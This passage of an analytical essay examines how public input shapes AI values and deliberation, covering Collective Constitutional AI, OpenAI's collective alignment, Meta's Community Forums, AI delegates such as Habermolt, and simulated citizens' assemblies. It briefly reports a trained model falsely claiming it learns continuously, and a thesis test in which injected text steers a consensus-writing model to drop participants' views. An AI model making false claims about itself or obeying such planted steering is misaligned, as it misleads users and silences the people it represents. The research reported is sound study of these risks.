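The last two rows are Elo scores, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. People compared each pair of models 500 times. A lead of 22 points is small. It means the model trained on Anthropic's list would win about 53% of comparisons on harmlessness. Huang and colleagues describe this difference as only just significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference.

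The clearest result came from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about ambiguous situations. The public's model scored lower for bias on all nine dimensions, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the difference "clear but small". The emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability, but with only one model trained per list, we can't tell how much the scores would vary if the team trained the models again.

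Another test compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of different political groups in the US. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, and the public's model was two to three percentage points less similar to every group than the other model was. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The result makes sense if the Americans who chose its rules wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views.

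Individual responses show the effects of the lists of principles. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other gave no view. The public's model would not tell a scary story, in line with a principle favouring the "least scary" response. It also falsely answered that it learned continuously, while the other model correctly answered that it couldn't. The public's list includes a principle favouring responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", which apparently outweighed several principles about truth. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models diverge.

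### The developer inside the circle

Here the circularity objection applies directly to the developer. Anthropic's models, wording and training methods helped to produce the public's position, which then defined what Anthropic's model should value. The company's constitution supplied some of the seed statements, the number of ideas to keep and the style of the final principles. The nearest written standard for judging whether the trained model followed the public's wishes was therefore a document that Anthropic had helped to shape.

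The vaguer the public's rule, the more of its content comes from the developer, through the grader model. A principle about privacy limits what the grader can reasonably prefer, but one about "good qualities" hardly limits it at all, so the grader has to rely on whatever idea of goodness it acquired from earlier training.

Some of the evidence for success was also circular. The researchers asked the public's model whether it agreed with one of the public's principles, and it answered that it did. But training had rewarded it for fitting those principles, so its answer shows only that the training had some effect. Huang and colleagues define success as behaviour consistent with the public's preferences, and they acknowledge having no direct measure of this.

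The participants' votes do provide an independent standard. The researchers published the anonymized data and the code, so anyone can apply a different cut-off or score and see which principles remain. But Anthropic doubts that the team could have trained the model without working closely with the inventors of Constitutional AI, so in practice outsiders can check the list of principles but cannot repeat the training to check the model.

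Asking the public again would have been a better check. The published process has no step in which participants saw the 75 principles or tried the finished model. This needn't have cost much. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, by Konya and colleagues (2023), describes a process where a language model drafted policies from statements that participants agreed on, experts refined them, and the public voted on the result. It took two weeks and cost about $10,000 for more than 1,500 participants. Overall support for the guidelines was 75–81%, and it was at least 70–75% in every demographic group measured. Anthropic could have held a similar vote between the 75 principles and its own constitution, without telling people which was which. Approval of a single list would be weaker evidence, since people often endorse several incompatible things.

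The developers were open about much of this. In its post, Anthropic concedes "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values" and discusses its judgment calls one by one, because companies usually don't disclose them. Huang and colleagues write that they take seriously the risk of invoking democratic legitimacy to justify a model's principles, and they do not claim that their participants speak for the whole US public.

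The Collective Constitutional AI researchers treat their choices as possible sources of measurement error, which could make the list a less accurate record of what people prefer. That makes sense if merging statements distorted someone's meaning. It makes less sense for the cut-off, because the votes don't show how many principles the public wanted. In choosing a cut-off, the researchers were helping to make the public's position, and they can justify their choice only by having people accept it or by showing that other choices give much the same result.

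### What reached released models

Both were research models, and Claude itself continued to use Anthropic's constitution. The public's principles had some influence on that constitution. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported in the model card that it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which it credited to this research. The company chose this one principle from the public's 75.

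In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of short rules with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants from Claude. Its staff wrote the document, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and the company did not present a public vote as part of the drafting. The change makes the 2023 method harder to repeat, since people can vote on short rules much more easily than on a long argument. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* had expressed the hope that developers would build such processes into their main models. The Project has since worked on Global Dialogues, which gathers views about AI from people in many countries.

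OpenAI has gone further in using public input on the Model Spec, the published document that governs how the models in its products should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

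OpenAI read this as broad agreement with the Model Spec, but some of it may be agreement with the model that applied the Spec. As the company acknowledges, that model had already learned from human preference data, so it might have matched people's rankings fairly well without any Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the responses with no Spec, or with a deliberately different one. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be very weak evidence that people agree with the Spec.

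The researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted amendments and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher drafted the amendments and a model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed preferences that the automated version missed, such as that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

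OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to accept, defer or reject, weighing them against safety policy and product plans, and the participants never saw the final proposals. The company said that the accepted changes would appear in the next version of the Model Spec, so the results of this exercise were taken up more definitely than those of most of the assemblies. It also said that changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority were less likely to be adopted, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

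## Meta's Community Forums: deliberative polls commissioned by a company

Anthropic's researchers had to make many decisions between the public's votes in 2023 and the finished model. Meta's public consultations leave fewer such decisions after the vote. Since 2022 the company has held or joined six of them, called Community Forums. In five, people discussed a fixed list of proposals and then rated each one in a survey. The collective position was a table of poll results, and no language model wrote any of it.

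### How a deliberative poll works

These five forums used deliberative polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed because ordinary polls collect answers from people who may know little about a subject. A deliberative poll gives a sample of the public a chance to think first:

1. Pollsters recruit a random sample of the population and survey it.
2. Participants receive briefing materials that give arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks the materials for balance.
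3. Small groups discuss the proposals and agree on questions for experts.
4. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the original survey again.

Fishkin wants to learn what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider an issue. Revel, who has since joined Meta's AI research lab, and Pénigaud point out that this is the public's hypothetical will, not its actual one. A company that follows it is acting on views that most of the public doesn't yet hold and may never adopt.

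Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree on anything. A view with 5% support appears in the results as 5%, whereas a Habermas Machine session ends with one statement for the group. However, poll participants can only rate proposals that somebody else wrote, so they cannot adopt a compromise that isn't on the list.

Organizers also survey a control group, which answers the same questions at about the same times but doesn't deliberate. If support for a proposal rises by 12 points among participants and by 3 in the control group, the forum probably accounts for about 9 of the 12 points.

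### From virtual reality to AI glasses

Meta lists six forums on its website.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Misleading climate content (pilot) | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 32 countries | More than 6,300 |
| October 2023 | Principles for chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | Personalized AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
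| November 2025 | AI agents, with five other companies | India, US | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | India, US | 550 |

The December 2022 forum was the first that Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. Participants considered how far a platform's owner should police private, "members-only" spaces in the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that they deliberated in 23 languages on 56 proposals, and that a control group of comparable size answered the same surveys.

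Participants became more willing to let the platform intervene. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Support for making creators take a moderation course after repeated bullying in their spaces rose from 67% to 78%. Harsher measures had less support, and only 43% would have removed such spaces altogether.

According to the Lab's summary, the sample "declined to endorse more severe punishments". One of its examples is a proposal to stop these creators from making money off their spaces, which 54% supported and which would have passed under majority rule. A deliberative poll has no rule for what percentage counts as a decision, so whoever summarizes the table has to choose one.

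The 2023 forum took place over one weekend, and each country deliberated separately in its own language. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, give results for 38 proposals. These are some of the largest changes:

| Proposal | Country | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be humanlike | Spain | 38% | 54% |
| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside it | US | 43% | 58% |
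| Chatbots should say that they are bots in every response | Spain | 22% | 6% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | US | 44% | 34% |

The last row is good evidence that deliberation can matter. Before the weekend, 44% of Americans favoured this silent use of past conversations and 36% opposed it. Afterwards, 52% opposed it. Spanish opinion reversed in the same way, so an ordinary poll in either country would have led a company to the opposite conclusion.

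Other shifts seem to have come more from undecided people making up their minds during the discussions than from opponents changing theirs. On the entertaining chatbot, American support rose by 15.6 points, while the "don't know" share fell by 10.6 and opposition by only 2.7.

The wearables forum asked what smart glasses should be allowed to record. According to a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab report (2026) on the American participants, opposition to glasses that decide for themselves when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%.

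### The automated moderator

The small groups met by video on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Fishkin's lab built with a Stanford team led by the computer scientist Ashish Goel. The software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, nudging people who hadn't spoken, intervening when someone was uncivil and moving the group through the proposals and the arguments about them. Near the end of each discussion, it helped the group formulate its questions for the experts. It didn't write proposals, summarize opinions or predict votes.

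Automation makes these forums much easier to run on a large scale. Meta says each group had eight to ten people, so the metaverse forum must have involved at least 630 groups, and human moderators would have had to cover 23 languages. But a moderator that decides who speaks next and when to move on can affect what people hear. As with the Habermas Machine, one program running every group could also give them all the same slant.

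Participants mostly trusted the platform. In the metaverse forum, 73% thought it tried to make sure the group considered opposing arguments. In the wearables forum, more than 90% of the Americans agreed that it gave everyone a chance to take part, though 20% also agreed that it "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions".

It is hard to know whether 20% is a lot, because participants might suspect a human moderator just as often. We can't tell from the forums, since the software ran all the small groups. If people had moderated a random half of them, the organizers could have compared the two sets of groups on speaking time, participants' ratings and changes of opinion. Participants gave similar ratings to most other aspects of the platform, but those ratings would be a poor substitute for such a test.

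For the wearables forum, the Lab added a chatbot that answered questions using only the briefing materials, and 56.5% of the American participants used it. This gave the briefings more influence, because people who wanted to know more got their answers from the same text.

### Positions that don't fit together

Participants rated each proposal separately, and no step in a deliberative poll checks whether the results are compatible. In the 2023 forum, 78% of Brazilian participants wanted developers to train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance. But 64% agreed that users should be allowed to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law, so at least 42% must have supported both. Because many individuals held views that are difficult to combine, this isn't the discursive dilemma.

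Wording probably explains part of the conflict. Only 38% of Brazilians supported another proposal, that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". The percentages were similar before the discussions, so a weekend of deliberation hadn't removed the conflict.

The American answers about glasses in public places would be of limited use to a regulator, though they are not strictly inconsistent. While 64.5% opposed having no rules, only 39% wanted governments to decide how people can use the glasses, 24% wanted companies to, and 20% would have left it to the AI assistant on the glasses. The only option with majority support, at 68%, was for people to decide for themselves based on social norms. Under Pettit's straw-vote method, the participants would have seen this result and been asked who should make the rules they wanted.

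The countries' answers also conflict. After deliberating, 64% of Brazilians but only 42% of Americans supported letting users interact with chatbots in any legal way. Chang and colleagues sensibly say the forum should be seen as four independent deliberations, but a company that wants one global policy still has to decide how to combine them.

### How representative were the participants?

Deliberative polling depends on the sample resembling the public. For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its volunteer panels. About a third expressed interest in the forum, and YouGov invited 3,974 of them. In the end 1,545 took part, about 9% of those interviewed. YouGov then weighted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education.

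Chang and colleagues conclude that the results generalize to the four populations, but the American participants may have been unusually interested in AI. They report that 59.5% of the Americans had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the event. Seven months earlier, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, according to a figure that Anthropic's researchers cited. Weighting by age and education would not correct for such a difference in interest.

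The effect on the results may have been small, because users and non-users of chatbots generally held similar views. Where they differed, non-users tended to be more cautious, so the forum may have understated the public's caution. Its sample was still broader than Anthropic's, whose participants had to pass screening questions about AI.

The control group came from the same pool of interested people, a strength of the design. However, 74% of the control group completed the final survey, while only 39% of the people invited to deliberate turned up, and those willing to spend a weekend deliberating may differ from the rest. In the wearables forum, participants and controls had similar demographics, and their initial views differed significantly on only two proposals. But the American report doesn't give the control group's final answers, so its before-and-after percentages include any change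 that would have happened without the forum.

In all ten country samples from 2023 to 2025, the share of participants who thought that AI had a positive impact on their lives also rose after deliberation, by between 1 and 12 points. A sponsor that sells AI products would welcome this result, and slanted briefings could have produced it, but so could learning what the tools do. The 2023 results don't look like the effect of simple promotion, because the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data also rose, from 57% to 69%.

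These considered views did not predict later public opinion. At the end of the 2023 forum, 54% of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. In 2025, a new American sample started the forum at 38% and ended it at 47%.

### Who chose the questions

Meta chose the subjects and, in 2023, the four countries. It focused the metaverse forum on closed spaces, saying it wanted advice on products such as Horizon Worlds, its virtual-reality platform. Stanford and other outside experts helped Meta develop the briefing materials, and an advisory committee vetted the materials and supplied many of the expert panellists.

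These safeguards keep the arguments about each proposal balanced, but they don't cover the choice of proposals. The 2023 proposals covered how chatbots should behave, including whether they should be humanlike and what they should remember. None addressed whether companies may train chatbots on their users' posts, or who should enforce the public's answers. Participants chose the questions that went to the experts, but they couldn't add proposals to the survey.

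The two forums of November 2025 went somewhat further. The wearables survey asked who should decide how people use the glasses, and most Americans rejected companies for that role in every setting it covered. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta as sponsors of the forum on AI agents. Six companies may have less control over an agenda than one, though all six sell or use the technology. Academics and civil society groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, vetted the forum's briefings. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if, for example, a person had to approve the final action.

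### What Meta promised and what changed

Before the metaverse forum, Meta said in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) that it would publish the results with "a response and an explanation of any actions we'll take". This is weaker than the rule in vTaiwan, because Meta promised to explain only the actions it took, not those it declined to take. Its announcement of the chatbot forum, *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), was more tentative, saying only that participants' principles "could then help inform our systems".

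The most specific result is mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta says the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer the tool to people who build worlds on Horizon. A proposal about video from members-only spaces had 71% support, but neither Meta's overview of the forums nor its page on this one gives the company's decision on it.

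Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the chatbot forum's findings guided features such as user notifications, informed the company's approach to chatbot memory, and helped a team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. These claims are more specific than general assurances, but the page omits dates and what the teams had planned before the forum, so outsiders can confirm that a feature exists but not that the public's answers caused it.

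Meta's summary of the results on chatbot memory is selective. It reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use people's past conversations as long as users know about it, and 74–84% of participants in each country did support this. Support was higher in every country, at 78–88%, for a version that also let users see and delete their chat history. Meta's sentence about memory omits that condition, although the page mentions user controls elsewhere. The first version already had 67–78% support before deliberation, so Meta would have learned nearly the same thing from an ordinary poll.

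The claims about the later forums are vaguer. Meta's pages on the 2024 forum and the forum on AI agents list findings but no product changes. The *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says Meta's product teams "receive briefings" on the work.

### A poll that the sponsor need not obey

The case for the forums rests mainly on features that most company consultations lack. Pollsters chose the participants instead of letting a product's keenest users volunteer, the participants heard opposing arguments, and the Lab published results that Meta might not have liked. Outsiders can use the tables to check the company's summaries, as they can with chatbot memory. Participants also learned something about AI. In the wearables forum, the share of Americans who could define an AI "hallucination" rose from 38% to 55%, although only 13% could say afterwards what kind of data language models use.

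The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that ran the 2023 forum for Meta, judged from earlier deliberative processes that such forums produce "concrete and actionable recommendations". Many of the proposals are actionable, in that they describe something a platform could do soon, but a company can also ignore them or use them for another purpose. In June 2026 a trade show presented the wearables findings in a session called *Accelerating Adoption for AI Wearables*, which treated the public's reservations as information for selling the product.

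A company isn't obliged to follow a poll it commissions, and there are good reasons why it might not. Some answers conflict, some may be illegal in one country, and participants don't know what each proposal would cost. Meta could still respond to all 38 proposals from 2023 by publishing a list of which ones it adopted, changed or rejected, and why. After the metaverse forum, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously, and such a list would let them check whether it had.

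## AI delegates and simulated publics: models that stand in for citizens

An AI delegate is a model that is given one person's views and deliberates or votes in that person's place. Delegates are meant to let people take part in discussions they have no time to attend. Turnout for such discussions can be low, as it was at Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, where most of the people invited did not attend. Some researchers go further and simulate a whole public, using models that do not represent particular people.

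### The standard for a stand-in

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that a good representative leads the group to the outcome it would have reached with the person present, or at least to one that is worth as much to everybody involved. They think that matching a person's words is a reasonable way to train a delegate but a poor way to judge one. As a test, it is too strict about spelling and tone, which usually make no difference to the outcome, and too lenient about small errors early in a discussion, which can grow as others respond to them.

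Researchers tested delegates on records from the Habermas Machine experiments. A trained model read the question, one participant's opinion and the first group statement, then wrote a critique on that participant's behalf. In one case the participant had worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people out of the country, and the delegate's critique made the same point. Matching the participant was easier than it looks, because the opinion the model read already included this worry.

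The researchers then had the mediator revise the statement using the delegates' critiques. Another model estimated how much the participants would agree with the revised statements, which no participant rated. With trained delegates, the estimates fell little or not at all, even when delegates replaced the whole group. Untrained models did significantly worse.

The standard is also easy to meet when the person represented has little influence. When delegates replaced only one critique, the revised statements were about equally close to the originals whichever model had written it, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. A bad delegate for someone with an unusual view could therefore pass the test, since her own critique would have changed nothing either. The formal definition would help rule this out because it requires equivalent outcomes under a range of procedures,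 but the experiment used only one.

Jarrett and colleagues intend their delegates for trying out a procedure before people use it, not as substitutes for human accountability.

### How Habermolt works

During a research fellowship in 2026, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt, a public website where AI delegates deliberate for their users. Each view passes through five stages. By May of that year, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions.

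1. Eliciting. The delegate interviews its user in a chat, either in general or about a particular topic.
2. Storing. It writes whatever seems worth keeping into a memory, a plain text document that the user can read and edit.
3. Defending. On a schedule the user sets, the delegate looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges its memory can cover. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences in her name. Its instructions are to take a clear position without hedging, and to admit it if the memory gives no clear signal.
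4. Combining. The delegates can read all the opinions and propose group statements. Each delegate ranks every statement, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The design adapts the Habermas Machine, but the delegates write the statements instead of a central model.
5. Revising. The user can change the memory, the opinion, the ranking or the proposed statement, and the site recalculates the winner at once. A weekly email shows her the action that a judge model considers most likely to have misrepresented her.

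Delegates don't argue with one another directly, so they defend a view only by writing, proposing and ranking. When somebody proposes a new statement, the site puts it in the middle of each delegate's existing ranking until that delegate next visits. In the meantime, the new statement beats any older one that most delegates ranked in their bottom half, even though most of them haven't read the new one.

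The interview may matter more than any later stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) gives an example from a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s. A parent asked about children's mental health online will lean towards a ban, but the same parent asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online will lean against one. A delegate could represent either answer perfectly. The parent would probably approve the record, since it contains what she said, so showing it to her would not reveal the effect of the question's framing. Habermolt could detect this effect by randomizing the order of the questions and comparing support for the ban between the two groups.

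### What Habermolt's data show

Delegates that wrote from memory alone produced rather similar opinions. On a measure where 1 means two texts are as close in meaning as possible, their opinions in the same deliberation averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Delegates that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747, and delegates with longer memories wrote slightly more similar opinions.

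This suggests that much of each opinion comes from the general tendencies of language models rather than from the user. The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people who complete one may hold more distinctive views. Similar opinions could also be accurate if the users really agree.

*Habermolt* studies the combining stage by comparing ten ways of producing a group statement across ten deliberations. Two judge models scored how practical each statement was, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy), and judged whether it or a baseline statement better represented each user.

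| Method | Practicality (two judges) | Beat the baseline (two judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own | 2.2 and 1.5 | 62% and 93% |
| One model, told to be specific | 3.9 and 2.9 | 26% and 87% |

Low, Duys and their co-authors conclude that statements can be representative or practical but not both. The first judge's scores support this, but in the second judge's scores the specific statements are much more practical and nearly as representative. The judges disagree so widely about the same statements that researchers need to ask users to rate the statements themselves.

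The most worrying result is that only eight of the 91 users whose delegates ran on the site and had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Low and Duys think that people don't check on a delegate when nothing depends on the outcome. Users' corrections often softened a claim, from "essential" to "supporting" or from "always" to "generally", or added a consideration the delegate had left out. The delegates were instructed not to hedge, which probably explains much of the softening. One user objected that central planning had failed in the USSR. The delegate rewrote the opinion to acknowledge this but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

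When a user corrects her delegate, the site doesn't record whether the delegate had misunderstood her or she had changed her mind. It also doesn't apply the correction to similar opinions the delegate has already submitted, so a more active delegate leaves more old errors in place. Low and Duys warn that a delegate nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

### Delegates in discussions of AI policy

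Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago have tested delegates in more controlled conditions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first ran 1,000 discussions in which delegates for invented people wrote rules for groups of AI agents. These people were so easy to please that every discussion ended as early as possible. The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict, dividing a budget among four priorities.

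In 5,947 simulated discussions, they randomly varied how delegates behaved and measured how close the group's budget came to what each invented person wanted. If a person wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group split it equally, the two budgets would be 80% similar. Delegates had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Speaking later also helped. Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the other four models tested, and those running on Mistral Large had less. So two people with identical views could have unequal influence because they subscribe to different companies' products.

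The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three processes in random order, on different topics:

- a discussion with four AI agents playing other people
- the same kind of discussion, with a delegate taking the person's place after an interview
- an interview with a single AI model, which then wrote the budget itself

On a ten-point scale, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, the delegate 6.9 and the single model 6.1. They rated direct discussion and the delegate about equally fair. In the headline result, delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% matches the questionnaire that followed each process. The same calculation gives 58% for the side-by-side ratings at the end and 40% for the ratings during the discussions, so the size of the benefit depends on the measure.

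Participants generally thought their delegates had represented them accurately, and differences in accuracy explained almost none of their preference for speaking for themselves. Some complained of having no agency, which a more accurate delegate would not fix, and one felt that the delegate had been "steamrolled".

All the other speakers in these discussions were AI agents, so the study can't show how delegates would compare with a discussion among people. Participants split about evenly when asked to imagine that comparison.

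### Models of Swiss lawmakers

Public figures leave a record, so a model can represent them without an interview. For his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built models of 138 Swiss members of parliament from their votes, speeches and other documents from 2003 to 2023. He then tested whether the models could write statements on 12 proposals, which went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026, that reflected the range of opinion within each of six parties better than the party's own press releases did.

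Each model wrote a position tied to its lawmaker's actual vote on the proposal. Another model, acting as mediator, drafted four short statements for the party. The lawmakers' models rated them and explained what was missing, and the mediator revised the best one. This went on for five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero sorted each party's lawmakers into factions by their past votes and counted a faction as covered if its models rated a statement at least 3.75 out of 5 on average.

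The lawmakers never rated the statements or the press releases. The models that judged the final statements had also given the mediator five rounds of feedback on how to improve them, an advantage the press releases didn't have. As a check, Gudiño-Rosero repeated the comparison with ratings from a model that read the lawmakers' speeches on the same proposals. The table shows how often the generated statements clearly covered more factions than the press release, and how closely the two kinds of rating agreed about the press releases (1 is perfect correlation).

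| Party | Better, rated from past records | Better, rated from speeches | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |

The results for the Social Democrats and the Greens hold up well. The Liberals' result depends mostly on the choice of ratings. For the Centre, both sets of ratings favour the generated statements, but they barely agree on which lawmakers a press release represents, so it is hard to say whose views the statements captured. For the small Evangelical People's Party, the generated statements did better in only three of seven cases.

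Press releases are also a demanding benchmark in only some respects. Gudiño-Rosero points out that parties write them partly to project unity, and that a statement that includes every faction's concerns may hide disagreements that voters need to see. The lawmakers' positions were fixed throughout, so the models could search for better wording but couldn't revise those positions.

Another chapter of the thesis tests sabotage, using opinions from British participants. Gudiño-Rosero added text to steer the model that writes the consensus statement, for example by telling it to drop certain views. Standard models were widely vulnerable, especially when opinion was finely balanced. A trained defence substantially reduced the problem. Delegates would make such attacks easier, because one person could enter several delegates.

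### An assembly without citizens

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) finds that large language models make fairly consistent choices when asked which of two outcomes they prefer, and that some of the values these choices imply are alarming. It proposes retraining models to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Unlike the person an AI delegate represents, the simulated citizens cannot object.

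The researchers simulated the assembly by drawing six profiles from US census data for each question, including age, occupation, income and state, and randomly making each a Democrat or a Republican. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then chose between the two outcomes as each of these people might. If four of the six chose the first outcome, the target was a two-thirds preference for it. The researchers trained a smaller Llama model to match these targets on about 10,000 questions and tested it on others. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly fell.

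The simulated citizens never spoke to one another, so this was a very small poll rather than an assembly. If 60% of all such profiles favoured an outcome, six drawn at random would split evenly 28% of the time and give the other side a majority 18% of the time. Training on thousands of questions averages out some of this noise, but it can't correct a slant in the model that plays the citizens. The researchers added another slant by instructing the model not to assume far-left views when playing a Democrat or moderate views when playing a Republican. They may have meant to offset a bias in the model, but the instructions also partly determined the political views of their simulated public.

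The circularity objection is strongest here because every step used the same family of models. The larger model supplied the citizens' opinions, its answers replaced their deliberation, and the smaller model learned the result. The 90.6% figure shows that one Llama model learned to imitate another. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, by contrast, outsiders can check Anthropic's list against the votes of a thousand people.

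The simulated assembly also fails Revel and Pénigaud's requirement that a representation of the public respond to real changes in what people want. If every American changed their mind about a carbon tax tomorrow, the census profiles would stay the same, and so would the simulated votes. Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a supercomputer interviews one voter a year and then decides who should govern, whereas the simulated assembly interviews no voters.

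There is still a case for the proposal. Mazeika and colleagues call their method preliminary, and the training step would work just as well with votes from real people. Without the method, models would still pick up preferences in training, whether or not anybody chose them. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. A crude stand-in for the public could be better than preferences like these. It also makes the scale possible, since no real assembly could answer all 12,746 questions in the full set.

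Gudiño-Rosero's thesis offers some support from Brazil, where volunteers chose between policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. Models trained on these choices predicted the volunteers' other choices better than a rule that assumed they always backed their own side. Adding the predictions to a random sample of real answers also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. But those models started from real answers, while Mazeika and colleagues didn't use any.

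A modest survey could show whether the simulated votes resemble the public's on a set of 300 questions, and where they differ most. If 1,000 people each answered 30 of the questions, every question would get 100 answers, which would be enough for this comparison.

### When a person changes her mind

A delegate has to keep up with its person's views as they change, which makes Jarrett and colleagues' standard harder to apply. Had the person been present, the discussion might have changed her mind. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and by 13.9 when a delegate spoke for them. Some of this movement may be the ordinary inconsistency of answering a question twice. Where represented participants did change their minds, the delegate ended the discussion defending a budget its person no longer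 wanted. A delegate that let the other side persuade it could also misrepresent her, since she might not have been persuaded.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a delegate tracks changes of mind. If 15 people in 100 change their minds, a delegate that always repeats each person's first answer will be right for 85 of them but wrong for all 15 who changed.

A better test would question people and their delegates separately, then do so again some weeks later. In between, the researchers would show a random half of the people new arguments on some of the questions, and the delegates would update in whatever way they normally do. Good evidence would have four parts:

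- Where a person's answer changed, her delegate's answer changed in the same direction and by a similar amount.
- Where her answer stayed the same, so did the delegate's, including after the company replaced the underlying model.
- The delegate did better than the same model working from a stranger's memory, which would show that it was following her and not guessing what people in general think.
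- When the researchers reran the earlier decisions with the updated views, the group's outcomes matched those it reached with the people themselves taking part.

None of the studies described here reports such a test. It would also measure how long delegates take to follow changes in their users' views, because a delegate can only follow a change it learns about, and most of Habermolt's users never told their delegates that anything was wrong. Delegates could reduce the damage by treating old views as uncertain. For instance, if a user hadn't confirmed a position for six months, her delegate could ask her again before the next vote and abstain if she didn't reply.

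## Whether any of these cases forms a group agent

None of the seven cases meets all six conditions for a group agent. The public must hold consistent positions on linked questions, keep them over time and correct its own errors. Its members must knowingly go along with the arrangement and authorize someone or something to speak for the public, and a body must act on the result.

| Case | Linked positions fit | Positions last | Errors get corrected | Members go along | Authorized voice | Power to act |
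|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan | No check | No | Partly, in meetings | Yes | Partly | Government adopts or explains |
| Community Notes | No check | Yes | Partly, as ratings arrive | Yes | Yes, for single notes | Yes, automatic |
| Habermas Machine | Only within one statement | No | One round of critiques | Yes | Partly, by a final vote | None |
| Generative slates | No, by design | No | No | Partly | No | None |
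| Collective Constitutional AI | Left to the model | Fixed list | No | Partly | No | Anthropic trained a research model |
| Meta's forums | No check | No | No | Yes, as advisers | No | Meta may ignore them |
| AI delegates (Habermolt) | No check | Partly, in each delegate's memory | Rarely | Partly | No | None |

The column on members favors these cases because it covers only those who took part. The 1,737 participants in the Uber consultation knew what they were doing, but people who have never heard of a procedure can't go along with it. If any of these cases formed a group agent, its members would be the participants, not the public.

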